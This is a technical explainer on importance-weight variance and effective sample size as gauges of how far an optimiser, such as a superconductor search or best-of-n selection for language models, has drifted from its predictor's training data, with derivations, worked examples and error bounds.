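# Importance-weight variance and effective sample size as measures of how far an optimiser has moved from its training data

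## What are importance weights and the effective sample size?

An importance weight is the ratio of an input's probability under one distribution to its probability under another. Statisticians use these weights to make data from one source stand in for data from another. The effective sample size (ESS), which they calculate from a set of weights, is roughly the number of data points that still contribute meaningfully after weighting. Both tools come from survey sampling and from Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates averages by drawing random samples. Machine learning researchers also use them to measure how far an optimiser has moved from the data used to train the model that guides it.

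### A search for a better superconductor

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, give the example of a laboratory that wants a superconductor with a higher critical temperature than any on record. The critical temperature is the temperature below which a superconductor carries current without resistance. Making and measuring each candidate is slow and costly, so the laboratory fits a regression model to the materials it has already measured. The model predicts critical temperature from chemical composition, and a search algorithm uses these predictions in place of experiments. Such a model is a learned predictor, which people fit to data and then use in place of the true quantity.

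In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of compositions at random, scores them with the predictor, and shifts its probabilities towards compositions like the ones that scored well. The measured materials came from the training distribution, p(x), and the optimiser currently draws its compositions from the search distribution, q(x). The two distributions may start close together, but q(x) has to move away from p(x) if the search is to achieve much, because, as Fannjiang and Listgarten point out, a design problem is easy when its solution already lies among the training data.

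Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, where "covariate" means an input. The mix of inputs changes, but the rule that links input to outcome does not. A given compound has the same critical temperature, apart from measurement noise, whether a chemist picked it years ago or an algorithm proposed it this morning. In ordinary covariate shift the new mix comes from outside, such as from a new hospital or season, whereas here the search itself creates the shift and changes it every round. Everything below assumes that the rule stays fixed, because weighting the old records could not correct for a change such as a new instrument that reads five degrees higher.

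### Weighting old data

The importance weight of a composition x is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

A weight of 5 means the optimiser produces x five times as often as the training distribution does, and a weight of 0.1 means it produces x a tenth as often.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the weights do. Suppose every material belongs to one of two families, and the laboratory knows how far off the predictor is, on average, within each.

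| Family | Share of training distribution | Share of search distribution | Weight | Average error of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 2 kelvin |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5 | 12 kelvin |

Over the training distribution the average error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 kelvin. Over the optimiser's current proposals it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 kelvin. The laboratory can get the second figure from its old records alone, by multiplying each record's error by its weight before averaging: 0.9 × 0.56 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 × 12 is again 7, up to rounding. It works for any quantity f(x), because the training probabilities cancel:

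Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · f(x) = Σ q(x) · f(x).

The left side is an average over the training distribution, which the laboratory has samples from. The right side is the average that it wants. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.)

If f(x) is 1 everywhere, the left side becomes the average weight under the training distribution, and the right side becomes the sum of all the search probabilities, which is 1. So the average weight is 1, however far apart the two distributions are. In the table, 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 comes to 1 after rounding.

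The cancellation only works where p(x) is above zero, so it needs complete coverage, meaning that the training distribution gives some probability to every input the optimiser can produce. Suppose the optimiser makes a fifth of its proposals from a third family, C, to which the training distribution gives no probability. The average weight under the training distribution then drops to 0.8, because only 0.8 of the search probability is on inputs that the training distribution covers. Weighting cannot recover the missing fifth, since the training data has no records from C.

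Fannjiang and Listgarten use the weights to refit the predictor as well as to compute averages, a method they call autofocusing. After each round of the search, they refit the predictor to the same measurements but multiply each record's contribution to the fit by its current weight, so that the fit depends most on records from the region the optimiser is now searching.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

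With n records, the direct estimate of an average under the search distribution is (1/n) Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ). In practice people more often use the self-normalised form,

Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

which divides by the sum of the weights and not by n. The main reason is practical. Often one can compute a probability only up to an unknown constant, and then every weight is wrong by the same factor. Dividing by the sum removes that factor.

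Self-normalising introduces a small bias, because the estimate is now a ratio of two random quantities. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) puts this bias at the order of 1/n. The squared bias therefore shrinks like 1/n², while the variance shrinks only like 1/n, so the bias hardly matters for large samples but can matter a good deal for small or moderate ones. The self-normalised estimate often has lower variance than the unnormalised one, and Fannjiang and Listgarten describe it that way, but Elvira and colleagues note that this does not hold in every case.

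Self-normalisation has another drawback. In the example with family C, the weights average 0.8 rather than 1, which is a sign that something is missing. Self-normalisation removes this sign by rescaling the weights to average 1.

### The formula, by hand

The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If five records each have a weight of 1, the weights sum to 5 and their squares also sum to 5. The ESS is the square of the first sum divided by the second, or 25 / 5 = 5, so all five records count in full.

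Now let the weights be 4, 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. They also add up to 5, so the numerator is still 25. Their squares are 16, 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 16.345. The ESS is 25 / 16.345, or about 1.5, so the five measured materials now give about as much information on the optimiser's current proposals as one and a half would. After self-normalisation, the heaviest record has 80% of the total weight, so an error of 1 kelvin in that measurement moves the estimate by 0.8 kelvin, compared with 0.2 kelvin in a plain average of five.

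The ESS lies between 1 and n. If k of the records share the weight equally and the rest have none, the ESS is k, which is a good reason to read it as a count. Multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the ESS, so the formula works for weights known only up to a constant factor. Dividing the ESS by n gives the ESS fraction, which is 0.31 in the example.

A simple model shows why this ratio is the right one. Suppose that n independent measurements all have variance σ² and that their weights are fixed in advance. The variance of their weighted average is σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², which is σ² / ESS. A plain average of m measurements has variance σ² / m, so the weighted average is exactly as precise as a plain average of ESS measurements.

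The same number also measures how much the weights vary. When their mean is one, their sum is n, and the sum of their squares is n times one plus their variance. Substituting both into the formula gives

ESS = n / (1 + variance of the weights).

In the example, the mean of the squares is 16.345 / 5 = 3.269. Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 2.269, and 5 / 3.269 again gives 1.5. The variance must be calculated by dividing by n. *Conditional distributions for the nested Dirichlet process via sequential imputation* (2025) distinguishes this version from the one that uses the usual sample variance, which divides by n − 1. With five records, dividing by four instead raises the variance to 2.84 and lowers the effective sample size to 1.3, but with thousands of records the difference is negligible. As the sample grows, the variance of the observed weights approaches their variance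 under the training distribution, a quantity also called the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions.

Of 1,000 typical records from the two families in the table, 900 would have a weight of 0.56 and 100 would have a weight of 5, which gives an ESS of 360. The laboratory's 1,000 old measurements are then about as informative as 360 new measurements of materials that the optimiser proposes today.

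### Where the formula comes from

Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, set out the idea of an effective sample size in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Pollsters seldom reach everybody with equal probability, so they weight the answers. If young people are half as likely to respond, each young respondent counts double. The weights restore the balance of the sample but make the estimate noisier. Kish measured this loss of precision with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual survey design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect, so 1,000 respondents with a design effect of 2 give an effective sample size of 500.

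Kish estimated that unequal weights increase variance by a proportion equal to the square of the weights' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which gives the same formula as above. Little and Vartivarian, in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, call this a good approximation when the variable the weights are based on is only weakly associated with the survey outcome.

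Kong introduced the measure to importance sampling in a 1992 technical report at the University of Chicago. He compared the self-normalised estimate of an average from n weighted samples with the plain average of n samples drawn directly from the distribution of interest. Here the ESS is n times the variance of the plain average divided by the variance of the weighted estimate. This is the number of direct samples whose plain average would have the same variance as the weighted estimate. The two variances can rarely be computed, so Kong approximated their ratio.

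Elvira and colleagues reconstruct the derivation, and it is possible to condense it. Write h for the quantity to be averaged and μ for its average under the search distribution. For large n, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is about 1/n times the average, under the search distribution, of

w(x) · (h(x) − μ)².

Suppose the weight is uncorrelated with the squared deviation it multiplies. The average of their product is then the product of their averages. The average squared deviation is the ordinary variance of h, which also appears in the variance of the plain average and so cancels. The average weight under the search distribution equals the average *squared* weight under the training distribution, which is one plus the variance of the weights. The effective sample size is therefore n / (1 + variance of the weights), which does not depend on h.

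So the approximation treats the quantity being averaged, h, as roughly unrelated to the weights. Kong, Liu and Wong, who applied the measure in 1994 to a method for filling in missing data, acknowledged that the omitted term is not guaranteed to be small. They liked the result because it does not involve h, so one number serves for every average anyone might want. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also warns that the error may be substantial, but keeps the measure as a generic one for when many different averages are of interest. Elvira and colleagues are much more critical and doubt that the formula is a reasonable approximation at all. They also looked for a published derivation of its last step, in which the observed weights replace the unknown variance, and found only a 2010 post on Robert's own blog. They estimate that thousands of publications use the formula.

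Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, apply the same ratio and condition to language models that learn from text generated by an older copy of the model. They state that the variance of an update scales as 1/ESS under mild conditions, specifically when the weights are weakly correlated with each sample's contribution to the update. This is doubtful in a materials search, because large weights fall on unfamiliar compositions, where the predictor's errors are probably also larger and more scattered.

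### Two questions for one number

Researchers use the ESS to judge whether the reweighted records still give a reliable estimate under the search distribution. They also use it to judge whether the optimiser is relying on the predictor in regions where the predictor had little training data.

Both concerns appear in Fannjiang and Listgarten. To check the reweighted fit, they recommend tracking the ESS as the search proceeds, comparing it with the sample size that the predictor needs given its complexity, and skipping the refit when the ESS is too small. This is close to the use that Kong had in mind. Separately, they warn that the predictor's outputs, including its estimates of its own uncertainty, become unreliable beyond the training data, and that an optimiser that strays too far can end up with very poor designs. A laboratory that fits its predictor once, without reweighting, still faces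 this danger, but it has no weighted estimate to check and could use the ESS only as a gauge of distance.

The precision of a reweighted estimate and the accuracy of a predictor can differ. If a predictor contained the exact physical law, every prediction would be right even at an ESS of 2, although a reweighted estimate of the average critical temperature among the current proposals would be nearly worthless. With a million records and an ESS fraction of 0.001, the ESS is 1,000, which is plenty for estimating most averages. Yet the optimiser has plainly moved to a sparse region of the data, and there is little reason to expect a predictor fitted to all million records with equal weight to be accurate there.

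The reliability of an estimate therefore depends on the ESS as a count, while the ESS as a fraction of the sample indicates how far the search has moved from its training data. Another million records from the same source would double the count but leave the fraction unchanged.

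## Why does a low effective sample size suggest that a model is being used outside its data?

As the sample grows, the ESS fraction converges to a value that depends only on the training and search distributions and falls as they move apart. Together with the predictor's error on data from the training distribution, this value sets an upper bound on its average error on the optimiser's proposals. When the fraction is low, the bound is too loose to rule out large errors, which is a reason to distrust the predictions but does not prove them wrong.

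### From weights to divergences

As before, p is the training distribution, q is the search distribution and the weight w is q/p. Suppose for now that p gives some probability to everything the optimiser produces, so that the average weight over the training distribution is 1. The other quantities all come from the average squared weight, or second moment, which Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, call ρ:

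ρ = Σ p(x) · w(x)² = Σ q(x) · w(x).

The two sums are equal because p times w is q. The second sum is the average weight of the optimiser's own proposals, so if ρ is 10, the search produces its proposals, on average, ten times as often as the training distribution did.

The variance of the weights is their average square minus the square of their average, or ρ − 1. Since w − 1 equals (q − p)/p, the variance is also

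Σ (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x),

which is the usual definition of the chi-squared divergence.

The logarithm of ρ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi defined a family of divergences, one for each order α:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ p(x) · w(x)^α.

Setting α to 2 gives ln ρ. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches the KL divergence, which is the average of ln w over the optimiser's proposals. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest weight. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the divergence never decreases as α increases.

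Since the ESS is n / (1 + variance of the weights), the ESS fraction approaches 1/ρ, the population ESS fraction, in a large sample. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove this for any finite ρ, including when one knows the weights only up to a constant, in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*. For the two families of materials in the earlier table, ρ is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5², or about 2.78, so 1/ρ is about 0.36, which matches the earlier count of 360 effective records in 1,000.

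The KL divergence puts a ceiling on the fraction. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a set of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The KL divergence is the average of ln w over the proposals, and ln ρ is the logarithm of the average w over the same proposals, so KL ≤ ln ρ. Hence

ESS fraction ≤ exp(−KL).

If the KL divergence is 3 nats (measured with natural logarithms), the ESS fraction is at most 5%. The fraction is also at least one divided by the largest weight, because the average weight of the proposals cannot exceed the largest weight.

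A small KL divergence, however, does not guarantee a high ESS. Suppose 99% of an optimiser's proposals are distributed like the training data and 1% fall in a region that held one training input in a million. The weight in that region is 10,000, but the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weight over the proposals, and the logarithm is only 9.2 for 1% of them. The KL divergence is therefore about 0.08 nats, which limits the ESS fraction to at most 92%. The actual fraction is about 1%, because ρ is about 101, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% of proposals in the rare region.

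### Three optimisers

How fast the fraction falls depends on how the optimiser moves. The simplest case is a normal distribution that slides along without changing its width. Measure the input in standard deviations of the training distribution, so that the training mean is 0, and let the optimiser move the mean to m. The logarithm of the weight is then

ln w(x) = m·x − m²/2.

Doubling ln w gives the logarithm of w², and averaging w² over the training distribution gives ρ = exp(m²). The average of ln w over the proposals, whose mean is m, is the KL divergence, m²/2. The ESS fraction is therefore exp(−m²), or exp(−2 KL), which is the square of the upper bound from Jensen's inequality.

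| Shift, in standard deviations | KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling, exp(−KL) | ESS fraction | Effective records out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 3,679 |
| 2 | 2 | 14% | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.1% | 0.012% | 1.2 |

*Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale* (Iso and Wang, 2026) gives a more general version. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, the ESS fraction is exp(−V), where V is the variance of those logarithms. In the sliding example, V is m².

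This case also describes some reinforcement learning. A language model is a policy that assigns probabilities to answers, and training often rewards high scores while penalising KL divergence from the starting policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the ideal result of such training. The new policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), up to a constant, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the rewards of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the log weights are also normal, with variance β²σ². The reward distribution then shifts up by βσ standard deviations, and the ESS fraction is exp(−β²σ²).

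Small shifts in many features add up. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergences add across independent features, so ESS fractions multiply. An optimiser that moves each of 60 independent features by a fifth of a standard deviation has an ESS fraction of exp(−60 × 0.04), or 9%, although no single feature would look unusual on a chart. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of features when all of them play a similar role, but much more slowly when later features matter less and less. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that including another feature can never raise the population ESS fraction.

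Other optimisers work by selection. Suppose a laboratory draws compositions from the training distribution and keeps only the share s that meet a criterion. The search produces the surviving compositions 1/s times as often, and the rest get a weight of zero. So ρ is s × (1/s)², or 1/s, and the ESS fraction is exactly s. If 2% of compositions meet the criterion, the effective sample size is 2% of the actual sample size. Fannjiang and Listgarten prove this result as Proposition S2.2 in the supplement to their paper, for a design method that conditions on success. Every surviving composition has the same weight, so taking logarithms before or after averaging gives the same result, and the ESS fraction equals exp(−KL).

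The equality holds only if the predictor gives every composition a success probability of 0 or 1. The predictor in that design method can give intermediate probabilities, and the weight is a composition's probability divided by the average. If every composition had a 10% chance of success, conditioning on success would leave the distribution unchanged, and the ESS fraction would be 100% rather than 10%. With graded probabilities, the proposition's value is a lower limit on the ESS fraction.

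The third optimiser is best-of-n selection, which people use with language models. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. (In this paragraph and the next, n counts answers, not records.) Replace each score by its rank u, the share of the model's possible answers that score lower. If scores are continuous, the rank of a single answer is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that all n answers rank below u is uⁿ, so the rank of the best one has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also its importance weight. The average of its square is n²/(2n − 1), and the ESS fraction is

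(2n − 1) / n².

Under best-of-n sampling, the effective sample size is 44% of the actual sample size for n = 4, 12% for n = 16 and 3.1% for n = 64. For large n it is close to 2/n. The KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 nats for n = 16. Mroueh derives both divergences and shows that the formulas are exact for continuous scores and upper bounds otherwise. The gap between the formula and the true divergence can be wide when a model has few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this gap can be arbitrarily large. These figures measure the distance from the language model that wrote the answers, and so from the reward model's data only if those data came from the same language model.

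At the same KL divergence, the three optimisers leave different amounts of usable data:

| Optimiser, each at a KL divergence of 1.84 nats | Largest weight | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 16% that meet a criterion | 6.3 | 16% |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 12% |
| Slide a normal distribution by 1.92 standard deviations | unlimited | 2.5% |

The more unevenly the weights fall across the optimiser's own proposals, the further the ESS fraction drops below exp(−KL).

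### When the variance is infinite

Importance weights can be unbounded without causing a problem. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the blog *Three-Toed Sloth*, gives the example of two normal distributions of equal width whose means differ by 0.05 standard deviations. The distributions are nearly indistinguishable, yet the weight grows without bound far out in one tail. Inputs with huge weights are so unlikely under both distributions that they contribute almost nothing to the average, and the ESS fraction is 99.75%.

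Changing the width is more dangerous. Let the search distribution have v times the variance of the training distribution, and a mean that lies m training standard deviations away. Van Erven and Harremoës give a general formula for normal distributions, which for order 2 works out as

ESS fraction = √(v(2 − v)) · exp(−m² / (2 − v)).

With no shift in the mean, the fraction is 87% at v = 1.5, 44% at v = 1.9 and zero from v = 2 onwards. At v = 2 and above, the squared weights grow in the tail at least as fast as the training probability shrinks, so their average is infinite, and so is the variance of the weights. An optimiser that spreads its proposals about 1.41 times as widely as the training data is therefore beyond the range of these measures, even if it is still centred on the data.

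Optimisers more often narrow their search as they converge, which can raise the ESS fraction. With a shift of 2 standard deviations, the fraction is 1.8% at unchanged width and 6.7% if the search distribution has half the training distribution's standard deviation. The fraction rises because the narrower search no longer reaches the outer tail of the proposals, where the weights were largest. By KL divergence, however, the narrower search is farther from the training distribution, at 2.3 nats compared with 2.0 for the wider one.

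Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, compared importance weights with finite and infinite variance. They trained a classifier on weighted points from one pair of normal distributions and tested it on points from another pair. When the training distributions had 0.75 times the standard deviation of the test distributions, the weights had finite variance and the error fell quickly as the sample grew. At 0.3 times, the variance was infinite, and with 5,000 training points the error was still close to 50%, no better than random guessing. The training data also covers the test distributions much more thinly in the second setting, so the experiment does not show how much of the failure comes from the infinite variance itself.

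If the training distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and the test distribution has one of 10, both centred on zero, the most extreme of n training points lies near √(2 ln n), and its weight grows roughly as n^0.99. This is almost as fast as the sample size grows, so a few extreme points dominate the total weight however much data the laboratory collects.

A lack of coverage, as with family C earlier, also makes the divergence infinite, but the ESS computed from the records may not reflect it at all. In an example from Van Erven and Harremoës, the training distribution produces only the first of two outcomes, and the other distribution produces each outcome half the time. Every training record has the same weight, one half, so the ESS fraction is 100%.

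### From the fraction to the predictor's error

Fannjiang and Listgarten use the term "oracle gap" for the average distance, over the search distribution, between the predictor's probability of success and the true one. They say that it is not clear how to estimate this gap, but the ESS fraction gives an upper bound on errors of this kind.

Let e(x) be the predictor's error, its prediction minus the true value. The mean absolute error over the optimiser's proposals is the weighted average Σ p(x) · w(x) · |e(x)|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of the weights is √ρ, so

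mean absolute error under q ≤ (root-mean-square error under p) / √(ESS fraction).

The laboratory can measure the error on the right-hand side with records from the training distribution that were held out of the fit. It should not use the fitted records, because almost any flexible model has a lower error on those than on new data. If the root-mean-square error on the held-out records is 0.1 and the population ESS fraction is 4%, the mean absolute error on the proposals is at most 0.1/√0.04 = 0.5. At a fraction of 100%, the limit would be 0.1.

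With the two families of materials, the mean error over the proposals can come very close to its ceiling. Suppose the predictor is off by 2 kelvin on every material in family A and by 12 kelvin on every material in family B. Its root-mean-square error over the training distribution is then 4.24 kelvin. Dividing by the square root of 0.36 gives a ceiling of 7.07 kelvin, and the actual mean error over the proposals is 7 kelvin. The two values are close because the errors are nearly proportional to the weights. The error in family B is six times that in family A, and the weight is nine times as large. If they were exactly proportional, the mean error would equal the ceiling. A predictor that was off by 3 kelvin in both families would have a ceiling of 5 kelvin and an actual mean error of 3 kelvin, at the same ESS fraction.

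An exact identity separates what the weights contribute from what they leave open. The average signed error over the proposals, minus the average signed error over the training distribution, is the covariance between weight and error, so it equals

r × √(ρ − 1) × (standard deviation of the error under p),

where r is the correlation between weight and error over the training distribution. At an ESS fraction of 4%, √(ρ − 1) is 4.9. With an error of standard deviation 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 then makes the predictor overestimate the proposals by about 0.1 more than it overestimates ordinary data. A correlation of 1 makes that 0.49, and a correlation of zero leaves the average error unchanged. The ESS fraction gives only the multiplier. The correlation depends on the true values, so no calculation from the inputs alone can supply it.

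There is reason to expect the correlation to be positive. An optimiser that seeks high predictions puts its weight where the predictor gives high values, and some of those values are high because the predictor overestimates. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that predictions over the training distribution have a standard deviation of 10 kelvin, and that each is the true value plus an independent error. Suppose also that both parts are normally distributed, and that the error has mean zero and accounts for a fifth of the variance. An optimiser then shifts the distribution of predictions upwards, as in the first example.

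| Shift | ESS fraction | Predicted gain | True gain | Mean absolute error | Ceiling on that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 10 K | 8 K | 3.9 K | 7.4 K |
| 2 | 1.8% | 20 K | 16 K | 4.9 K | 33 K |
| 3 | 0.012% | 30 K | 24 K | 6.4 K | 403 K |

The overestimate grows by 2 kelvin with each step, while the ceiling rises far faster. Anyone who read the ceiling as a forecast would have abandoned a search that was going well. But the small overestimates depend on the assumption that errors far from the data behave like errors close to it. The ceiling holds without that assumption, which the laboratory has hardly any records to check.

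A predictor can avoid the overestimate if it is calibrated, meaning that among all training inputs with a given prediction, the average true value equals that prediction. If the optimiser's weights also depend only on the prediction, the errors at each level of prediction cancel, and r is zero however low the ESS fraction falls. Calibration is difficult to confirm at the highest predictions, though, because few records have predictions that high.

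The same covariance identity applies when a generative model stands in for a distribution that physicists want to sample. Iso and Wang use such models to show that the ESS and the actual error can be only loosely connected. Their models draw configurations of a field on a grid of points, and the weights compare the correct probability of each configuration with the model's. In an exactly solvable case, they built two models with similar ESS. One gave a 32% error in the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the field responds to an outside influence. The other gave no error, because its mistakes were all in short-distance detail that did not affect the susceptibility. In a harder case with trained models, the ESS fraction fell below 0.1% on a 64 by 64 grid, while two averages of the magnetisation stayed within a few percent of the correct values. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods*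 (2024) states more generally that the ESS cannot fully determine how accurate importance sampling is for a particular quantity.

However, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that worst cases exist. The paper analyses language models that generate several answers and use a reward model to choose among them. Its proposition "Necessity of coverage" states that for any selection algorithm, there are a true reward and a reward model, consistent with a given average error on the original model's answers, for which the algorithm falls short of the best policy by an amount that depends on coverage. Someone who knows only the average error and the coverage cannot rule out such a case.

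### Estimating the error from old records

The laboratory can also estimate the error over the current proposals directly by reweighting its held-back records. The uncertainty of that estimate depends on the ESS expressed as a count.

Let the loss be any measure of error that never exceeds L in size. The weighted loss of one record then has an average square of at most L²ρ, and the average over n independent records has a variance of at most L²ρ/n. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean: the chance of a deviation of k standard deviations or more is at most 1/k². So, except with probability δ, the estimate lies within

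L · √(ρ / (nδ)) = L / √(ESS × δ)

of the true average loss over the proposals, where the ESS is n/ρ. Fannjiang and Listgarten give this interval as Proposition S2.1, adapting a lemma from *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018). With 1,000 records, a second moment of 10 and a failure probability of 0.05, the ESS is 100 and the interval extends 0.45 times the maximum loss either side of the estimate. To bring that down to 0.1, the laboratory would need 20,000 records.

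This interval is hard to use for materials because the maximum loss, L, is so large. For superconductors, Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest measuring squared error and setting L to the square of the highest plausible critical temperature. The highest in their dataset is 138.3 kelvin, so L is about 19,100. The interval then extends about 8,600 squared kelvin either side of the estimate, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of 92 kelvin, whereas their predictors started with an error of about 7 kelvin on fresh data. They add that the interval may be unreliable because the laboratory has to estimate ρ from the same erratic weights, so they recommend a liberal criterion for stopping the search or skipping a refit.

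Agapiou and colleagues prove a similar result for self-normalised estimates. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4ρ/n, which in large samples is about 4/ESS. With an ESS of 100, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.2.

Researchers appear to disagree about how many records an accurate estimate needs. According to *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), the number must be about as large as the chi-squared divergence. Agapiou and colleagues describe another result, in which roughly exp(KL) records are both necessary and sufficient if the logarithms of the weights cluster around their mean. For a sliding normal distribution, exp(KL) is the square root of ρ, so the second criterion requires a thousand records when the first requires a million. The results differ partly because they use different definitions of accuracy. The first requires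 good estimates of every quantity with a finite second moment under the training distribution, including quantities that are largest exactly where the weights are largest. The second concerns the average absolute error and depends on the clustering. An ESS of 1 or 2 may therefore understate how accurately a well-behaved quantity can be estimated.

Chebyshev's inequality is also wasteful when the weights have a known maximum. Cortes and her co-authors consider losses between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than M. They prove that, except with probability δ, the true average loss exceeds the weighted estimate by no more than

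2M · ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2ρ · ln(1/δ) / n).

With the same 1,000 records, a second moment of 10, a failure probability of 0.05 and a maximum weight of 50, this bound is 0.10 + 0.24, or 0.34. Its advantage over Chebyshev's grows as the laboratory requires more confidence. At a failure probability of 0.001, this bound is 0.60, while Chebyshev's is 3.2, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The paper also gives a simpler bound that uses only the maximum weight, but it is 2.1 even at a failure probability of 0.05, so the better bound is informative here because it uses the second moment.

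All of these figures apply to a predictor that the laboratory fixed before looking at the records. If it uses the weighted records to choose a predictor, it may pick one that merely happens to look good on them, and the bound has to cover every predictor it might have chosen. For a choice among 1,000 candidates, Cortes and colleagues add ln 1,000 to each ln(1/δ), which raises the 0.34 to 0.78. For infinitely many candidates and weights with no maximum, they prove that the excess is at most

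2^(5/4) · √ρ · [ (d · ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n ]^(3/8),

where d is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of predictors is. Maia Polo and Vicente rewrite √ρ as one over the square root of the ESS fraction, and conclude that a larger fraction gives a tighter guarantee. The guarantee is weak in absolute terms, however. With a pseudo-dimension of 10, a second moment of 10 and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound stays above 1 until the laboratory has more than 21,000 records, and flexible models such as neural networks usually have a far larger pseudo-dimension.

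Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with ρ, for weights that have a maximum, which shows that the dependence on ρ in the loose upper bound is more than a by-product of the proof. If the class contains a predictor that is always wrong, and the weights vary enough relative to their maximum, then for at least one predictor in the class the weighted estimate misses the true loss by at least √((ρ − 1)/(4n)), with a small but fixed probability. For 1,000 records and a second moment ρ of 10, this is 0.047, about a fifth of the 0.24 that ρ contributes to the upper bound for a single predictor.

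## How are the weights estimated, and what value counts as low?

The accuracy of a weight depends on which of its two probabilities are known. For language models, both are available. A materials laboratory may know only the probabilities from its own search algorithm, or it may have no probabilities, only samples of old records and new proposals. No single ESS counts as low in all of these cases, because the right limit depends on what the records are for and how much error the weights contain.

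### When both probabilities are known

Suppose an older copy of a language model wrote a batch of answers, and training has since changed the model. The old copy supplies the training distribution, and the new copy the search distribution. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each copy, we can compute the probability of every token given the text before it, then multiply these to get the probability of the whole answer.

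That product is often too small for a computer to store. With an average token probability of 0.4, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹⁸, while ordinary double-precision numbers stop near 10⁻³²⁴. Both probabilities round to zero, and the weight becomes 0/0. Logarithms avoid the problem:

1. For each token, subtract the old copy's log-probability from the new copy's.
2. Add up the differences over the answer, leaving out padding (filler tokens that make all the answers in a batch equally long). The total is ln w.
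3. Find the largest ln w in the batch and subtract it from all of them.
4. Exponentiate the results, then divide their squared sum by the sum of their squares.

Step 3 multiplies every weight by the same constant, which leaves the ESS unchanged. The largest weight becomes 1, so nothing overflows.

ByteDance's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025), part of the open-source training library verl, uses a similar calculation but limits ln w to between −20 and 20 instead of subtracting the maximum. It also truncates the weights, by default at 2, and computes the ESS from the truncated weights. Truncation steadies the training updates but makes drift look smaller. The five weights in the first section (4, 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1) had an ESS of 1.5, and replacing the 4 with a 2 raises it to 2.1. The ESS is therefore a better measure of drift when computed before truncation. For whole-answer weights,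 the code copies each answer's weight to all of its tokens and averages over tokens, so long answers count for more than short ones.

The old probabilities have to come from the program that generated the text. Training systems usually generate text with one program and update the model with another, and differences in numerical precision can make the two compute different probabilities even when the parameters are identical. Li (2025) warns in *Rollout Correction*, the guide to this part of verl, that many implementations ignore this difference.

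### When the training distribution has to be fitted

A materials laboratory can choose a search algorithm that computes q(x) for any composition. But the laboratory's old records reflect years of chemists' decisions, and no formula gives the probability that the chemists would have chosen a given composition. The laboratory has to fit a density model to the recorded compositions and divide q(x) by the fitted density.

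Small errors in that fit can change the ESS a great deal. Take the sliding normal distribution again, with a shift of 2 standard deviations and a true ESS fraction of 1.8%. Suppose that the laboratory fits a normal distribution with the right mean but slightly the wrong width. In a large sample it would find:

| Fitted standard deviation (true value 1) | Average weight | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|
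| 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.005% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 1.1 | 0.76 | 7.9% |

A fit that is too wide puts too much probability in the sparse region where the optimiser is working, so the search looks closer to the data than it is. The average weight, which should be 1, is a partial check if the laboratory records it before self-normalising the weights. When the ESS is very small, though, the average is too noisy to be much use.

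Random errors usually have the opposite effect. If the true log weights and the errors in the fitted log density are normally distributed and independent of each other, errors with standard deviation s multiply the ESS fraction by exp(−s²). With s = 0.5, two identical distributions would appear to have an ESS fraction of 78% instead of 100%.

### When neither distribution is known

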